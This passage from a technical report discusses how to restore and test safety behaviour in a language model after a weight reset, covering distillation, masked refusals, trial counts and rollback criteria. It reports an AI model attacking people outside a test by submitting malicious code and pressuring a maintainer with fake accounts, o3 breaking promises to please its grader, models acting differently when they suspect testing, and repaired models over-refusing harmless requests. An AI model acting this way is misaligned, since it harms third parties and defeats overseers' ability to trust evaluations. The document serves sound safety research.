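Choosing which layers or directions to protect requires a way to measure the behaviour they should preserve. Zong and colleagues could rank blocks of layers only because they could count the refusals each block added. Springer and colleagues' theory likewise defines each safe behaviour by a set of prompts and ideal responses, and derives the sensitive directions from that set.

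There may be no such set of weights for a disposition as broad as honesty or acceptance of oversight, meaning a willingness to let people inspect, correct or shut down the system. SafeAnchor's combined score includes a test of truthfulness, but answering factual questions correctly is only a small part of honesty. The relevant weights may also be spread so widely that protecting them would leave little of the network free to learn.

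Plasticity injection initially preserves every output, so engineers don't need to define the trait they want to keep. If the encoder stays frozen, the original model remains available inside the new one. An engineer could run both models on a broad range of prompts and measure how far their output probabilities differ. A large difference would show which replies people should examine, but not whether the model had become less honest.

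## Restoring safety behaviour and testing the result

An engineer who saved the weights from before a reset can compare the old model's outputs with the new model's, both to repair the new model and to test it. The engineer can train the new model to copy the old one, test it, add training data wherever it falls short, and test again. Repair and testing should alternate because a repair mainly restores the behaviour that its training data cover, and only testing can reveal what the data left out.

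### Distilling from the saved model

The most natural repair is distillation, with the saved safety-trained model as the teacher and the reset model as the student. For each stretch of text $x$, training reduces the divergence between their predictions of the next token $y$:

$$\sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}$$

Nobody has to write example refusals, because the teacher supplies one for any harmful request that it would refuse.

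The closest test of such a repair comes from unlearning research. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, damaged language models on purpose and then repaired them. Their method, UNDO, has three steps:

1. Train a model to suppress an unwanted ability.
2. Copy it, shrink the copy's weights and add noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the outputs of the suppressed model.

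The second step is a form of shrink-and-perturb:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of freshly initialised weights, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ scales the noise. Setting both to 1 gives a full reset. Most experiments used $\beta = 0.1$. With that value and $\alpha = 0.6$, the copy keeps 40% of each weight and gains noise 6% as large as a fresh initialisation, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights.

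The team tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.8 on two small models. The first, with 100 million parameters, had learned English and Korean and was then trained to suppress Korean. The second, with 300 million, was trained to suppress multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Distillation stopped once the copy regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the ability it was meant to keep, or after one pass through the pretraining data. To test whether the suppressed ability was gone, the team retrained each model on the suppressed material for up to 500 steps at ten learning rates and recorded the best result.

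A more heavily damaged copy took longer to repair and relearned the suppressed ability more slowly. In the language model, resistance to relearning grew roughly in line with $\alpha$ and was noticeable at 0.2, while in the arithmetic model it became meaningful only at about 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted material, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

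The repair worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model with about 2 billion parameters. The aim was to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and no noise, UNDO made this knowledge harder to relearn, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 4.88% lower on average. Stronger shrinking did lasting damage:

| Share of each weight kept | MMLU score after distillation |
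|---|---|
| 100% (original model) | 55% |
| 75% | 49% |
| 65% | 37% |
| 40% | 25% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The team blames too little distillation, since it used only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's pretraining data. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the small models had needed 20% to 35% of their pretraining data, which for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. A developer shrinking a model's weights by more than a quarter should therefore expect to need repair on the scale of pretraining.

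### What distillation leaves behind

Another experiment showed that two models can behave alike and still differ in what their weights contain. The team trained two students to imitate a teacher model that had never seen Korean. One student started from a model that knew Korean and the other from random weights. Both came to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, even on Korean text. But the student that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the other, which learned it about as slowly as the teacher did.

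Distillation restores the behaviour that the teacher displays on the distillation data, but anything else the old weights held may be lost. That loss is welcome if it removes dangerous knowledge behind a refusal, but harmful if it removes a safeguard against a rare kind of request that the data never included, and nobody will see the safeguard disappear. The student might still pick up traces of it from the teacher's probabilities on other text, but an engineer shouldn't rely on this.

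Including a few harmful requests doesn't guarantee that the student learns to refuse them. If they make up 0.1% of the data, a student with a divergence of 3 on them and 0.02 on everything else would have an average divergence of 0.023, which looks like a success. UNDO's stopping rule has the same weakness if an engineer uses it for repair, because it tracks only the ability that training is meant to keep. The engineer should measure divergence separately for each kind of harmful request and continue training until every measurement is low.

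In one of the attacks on Gemma, the team applied shrink-and-perturb, a plasticity-restoring method, with $\alpha = 0.05$ before retraining the model on dangerous material. RepNoise, a rival method for making unlearning last, was much more vulnerable to this attack than to others. A mild version of shrink-and-perturb can therefore make suppressed knowledge easier to recover in a language model. However, the team deliberately retrained the model on that knowledge and did not measure refusals.

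### How few safety examples may be enough

A full distillation may be unnecessary if the model still recognises harmful requests and has only stopped acting on that recognition. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B extra safety training until their attack success rate was zero. After they fine-tuned the models on 100 ordinary instructions for just 25 updates, the attack success rate rose to between 60% and 86%.

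Ten safety examples brought it back to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 ordinary instructions, 50 safety examples were enough. The repair mostly preserved general ability, although one Llama model lost 10.6 points on a test of yes-or-no questions. Starting each reply with a fixed apology, without retraining, cut the attack success rate from 60% to 2% in one Llama model and from 86% to 35% in another.

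These results suggest that fine-tuning had overridden the models' refusals without erasing them. Guo, Chen and colleagues also found that a signal in favour of refusing still built up through the layers of a damaged model, but a signal in favour of complying outgrew it. They restored 97% of the damaged model's preference for refusing by copying in the final layer's activations from the safe model. This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the final layer's activations almost directly determine the next token.

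*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reasoning models, which often refuse fewer harmful requests after learning to reason at length. Disabling the neurons most important for reasoning made two such models much safer, while disabling a random 20% of neurons made no difference, so reasoning had apparently masked their refusals. The team then trained small add-on matrices for 300 steps to make the full model's internal activity on harmful requests resemble that of the version with those reasoning neurons disabled.

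| Model | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after | School mathematics before | School mathematics after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33% | 0% | 88% | 87% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45% | 1% | 92% | 91% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% | 0% | 93% | 91% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23% | 0% | 94% | 94% |

The safety figures are probably slightly too favourable, because the team had used the same benchmark, JailbreakBench, to decide how many neurons to disable. On XSTest, which the team did not use for that decision, harmful replies fell from 8–27% to 2–5%. The method also worked on a medical model, where harmful replies fell from 66% to 6%, while accuracy on medical questions dropped from 77% to 74%.

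In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well six models predicted harmful texts before and after fine-tuning. The texts that were hardest to predict beforehand were largely still the hardest afterwards, with correlations of at least 0.77. The correlations were much lower for ordinary instructions. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour to less influential parts of the model rather than erasing it.

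### Why a reset may be harder to reverse

In all of these studies, the damage came from training, which adjusts existing weights and can leave most of the information in them intact. Random reinitialisation erases the information in every weight it replaces, so there may be no masked refusal behaviour left to recover.

The Korean experiment supports this worry by analogy. The student that began with random weights relearned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never known it. If refusals behave the same way, a fully reset model would need about as much safety training as one that had never had any. Shrinking the weights should require an amount between none and that of a full reset, because resistance to relearning grew with $\alpha$.

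Safety behaviour might be easier to restore if only the last layers were reset, since the earlier layers would probably still detect harmful requests. But the reset layers would have to relearn how to produce sensible text as well as refusals, so ten examples would almost certainly not be enough.

An engineer can measure how much restraint survives in the weights. Let $n_{\text{safe}}$ be the number of safety examples that the reset model needs to bring its attack success rate below some target. Let $n_{\text{pre}}$ be the number needed by a model from before safety training, after the same reset. The saving is

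$$1 - \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{pre}}}$$

If the first model needs 10 examples and the second 200, the saving is 95%, and the reset has mostly masked the refusals. A saving near zero means the reset has erased them. In that case, untested safeguards have probably gone too, and the engineer should distil on a broad range of data instead of adding a few refusals.

One shortcut for repairing fine-tuned models would backfire after a reset. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repair a model using only its weights from before and after fine-tuning. They split the change in each weight matrix into independent directions, keep the strong ones and delete the weak ones, which they treat as random noise. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength. Fine-tuning had lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 88% to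 75.5%, and the repair raised it to 84% without any safety data.

A random reset deliberately makes random changes to the weights, so the same filter would remove most of those changes as noise and restore the old weights, which had lost plasticity. An engineer could still use the filter on later training, with the repaired model as the starting point.

### What further rewards might build instead

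Many language models later undergo reinforcement learning, which could teach a model that has lost its restraint to do something worse than fail to refuse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

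They wanted to know whether a model does what its developer wants or what it believes its grader rewards. (The grader is the automated process that scores its answers.) The two usually agree, so the team changed the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. This is how often they broke it:

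| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to the grader's perceived preferences. Its average tendency to favour the grader's preferences over those of users or company leaders also rose during training on coding-style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The strength of this trend varied across the 14 tests.

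The study involved no reset, so applying it to resets is an inference. If a reset removes a model's habit of keeping to limits, and the developer resumes reinforcement learning before restoring that habit, the rewards may teach the model to respect limits only when it expects a grader to check. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so it would have done well on an honesty test if it expected the test to reward honesty.

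A developer would therefore be sensible to repair the model before any further reinforcement learning and to keep safety examples in the training data afterwards. Rewarding refusals during that training may not be enough, since the model might learn only that graders reward refusals. To test for this, the developer could repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on disposable copies of the model, one saved before the reset and one after the further training. If the gap between the two belief conditions has widened much more than in a model that wasn't reset, the reset has probably made the model more dependent on its graders.

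### Which models to compare

A single test at the end can't show where a model lost its restraint. The engineer should run the same tests, with the same prompts and settings, on five models:

| Model | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The saved model, before the reset | The starting level of safety |
| The model right after the reset | The immediate damage |
| The model after repair | How much the repair restored |
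| The repaired model after further training | Whether the repair lasts |
| A control with the same training but no reset | The damage that training would have done anyway |

The test should include a control model that skips the reset but trains on all the same data, including the safety examples, for the same number of steps. Without it, damage from the training could be blamed on the reset. Guo, Chen and colleagues raised the attack success rate from zero to as much as 86% by training on 100 ordinary examples, with no reset. Suppose a model's attack success rate is 1% before a reset and 12% after the reset, repair and further training. If the control reaches 9%, the reset accounts for only 3 of the 11 points.

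A reset could also do more or less damage depending on which random weights are drawn. Repeating it with at least three random seeds would show how much the outcome varies. If that takes too much compute on the full model, a smaller model from the same family can give a rough estimate of the variation.

Safety results from right after the reset need careful interpretation, because safety judges disagree about how to score nonsense from a badly damaged model. Testing general ability alongside safety will show whether the model can still carry out a harmful request.

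The engineer should also repeat the plasticity probe after repair, because distillation is a long stretch of training and could use up some of the plasticity that the reset restored. The probe should cover a subject the old model never learned. Otherwise the old model may seem more plastic merely because it is relearning, as the student with hidden Korean did.

### Tests beyond refusals

A repair can overshoot and make the model refuse harmless requests. In one of the fine-tuned Qwen models that Abro and Tahir tested, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 97% to 100% while refusals of harmless ones rose from 2.8% to 15.6%. Testing only harmful prompts would have missed the second change, so the test set also needs harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

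A random sample of requests would probably contain no rare triggers, so the engineer has to write test requests that include them. Any categories held back for testing should also stay out of the repair data. Failures in those categories would suggest that the repair taught the model particular refusals rather than restoring a general habit.

Agents need safety tests in which they can act, not just answer questions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack real people outside the test. It submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often attacked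 even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

A model may answer questions about harm correctly and still cause harm. For a model that uses tools, the tests should include long tasks in which the easiest way to finish breaks a rule, for example by using someone else's password or turning off a monitor. The engineer should score the model's actions and ignore its answers about how it would act.

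Relearning tests show how well a repair withstands further training. The engineer can fine-tune copies of the saved and repaired models on the same 100 ordinary examples and see which loses its refusals faster. If the attack success rate rises from 1% to 10% in the saved model but from 1% to 60% in the repaired one, the repair is shallow. Fine-tuning both copies on a few harmful examples is a harsher test.

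### How many trials the tests need

Small tests can't establish that failures are rare. If a model's true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1 - p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. With the 80 prompts that Peng's team used to map the safety basin, the limit would be 3.7%. HEx-PHI, the benchmark that Guo, Chen and colleagues used, has 330 prompts in 11 categories, according to Bach and colleagues, which gives an overall limit of 0.9%. But each category has only about 30 prompts, so a model could pass every prompt in one category and still have a failure rate of nearly 10% there.

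It takes many more trials to show that a reset has made a model worse. To distinguish failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with an 80% chance of success and a 5% risk of a false alarm, each model needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1 - p_1) + p_2(1 - p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

trials. For rates of 1% and 2%, this comes to about 2,300 per model. With only 330 trials each, the test would miss a doubling from 1% to 2% more than four times in five. "No significant difference" would then say very little about whether the reset was safe.

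| What the engineer wants to establish | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| The failure rate is below about 1% | 300, with no failures |
| The failure rate is below about 0.1% | 3,000, with no failures |
| A rise from 1% to 5% | About 280 per model |
| A rise from 1% to 2% | About 2,300 per model |

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. The engineer then looks only at prompts on which one model fails and the other doesn't. If the reset only adds failures, about 800 prompts are enough to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2%. If it also fixes some old failures, the test needs more.

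Sampling many replies to each prompt is a poor substitute for writing more prompts. A model that fails once on a prompt is likely to fail on it again, so the trials aren't independent. With $k$ prompts, $m$ replies to each and a correlation of $\rho$ between replies to the same prompt, the effective number of trials is

$$\frac{km}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

If 100 prompts get 23 replies each and replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 2,300 replies are worth only about 190 independent trials. Agentic tests are slow and expensive, so developers will rarely run 2,300 distinct ones. They should report the upper limit on the failure rate that their number of trials supports, rather than call the agent safe because it never failed in testing.

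### Models that suspect a test

More trials don't help if the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

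A cautious engineer could count only the trials the model didn't recognise as tests. If it recognised 43% of 300 clean trials, 171 would remain, and the upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 1% to about 1.7%. If it recognised 95%, only 15 would remain and the limit would be 18%. Even these limits may be too low, since a model may behave differently in real use than in tests it doesn't recognise.

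A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort the comparison between models. A reset might damage a model's ability to recognise tests, which would raise its attack success rate even if it was no less restrained than before. Further reinforcement learning could sharpen that ability and hide a real loss of restraint. The engineer should therefore measure suspicion in all five models. Detectors that read a model's internal activity need retraining after a reset, because the new weights may represent the same idea differently.

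Misbehaviour should still count as a failure when the model explains that it thought the situation was simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment.

This problem is likely to grow. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening in pre-release tests. Even with identical tests, a developer may find it harder to show that a reset model is safe than it was for the same model a year earlier.

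### When to roll back

The developer should set the conditions for abandoning a reset before seeing any results, because it is tempting to excuse a failure after paying for the training. Rolling back also requires the old weights, the optimiser's state and the training data, so all three should stay in storage until the new model has been in use for some time. Reasonable grounds for going back to the saved model are:

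- The upper limit on the failure rate, in any category of serious harm, is above the level the developer set beforehand.
- The repaired model fails significantly more often than the control.
- It takes a seriously harmful action in an agentic test, whatever reason it gives.
- It loses its refusals much faster than the saved model under the same further training.
- It learns new tasks no faster than the control, so the reset has brought no benefit to set against the risk.

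The fourth condition need not be final. A developer could distil again on broader data and repeat the tests with new prompts, since the repaired model may have learned only to pass the old ones. If a second attempt fails in the same way, the reset has probably erased more than the available data can restore, and a gentler method or the old model is the better choice.

Until the reset model passes its safety tests, it should be trained and tested without passwords, internet access or permission to change live systems. In constrained reinforcement learning, reset agents did much of their harm while they were still relearning what to avoid. A language model with access to email, payments or a company's code could also do harm while its safety training is only partly restored.

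Isolating the model during testing matters more than how well it appears to behave. After the July incident, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That standard also suits a model whose safety training may be partly missing.

Once the new model passes its tests, the developer can restore its permissions in stages, starting with actions that are easy to reverse and requiring a person's approval for the rest. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes how monitoring can trigger automatic safeguards or human review when a system does something worrying. But a monitor tuned to the old model may miss the new one's mistakes, so the developer should first check that it catches failures planted in the new model's transcripts. If it misses them, the model's permissions should stay restricted, even if the model has passed every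 other test.
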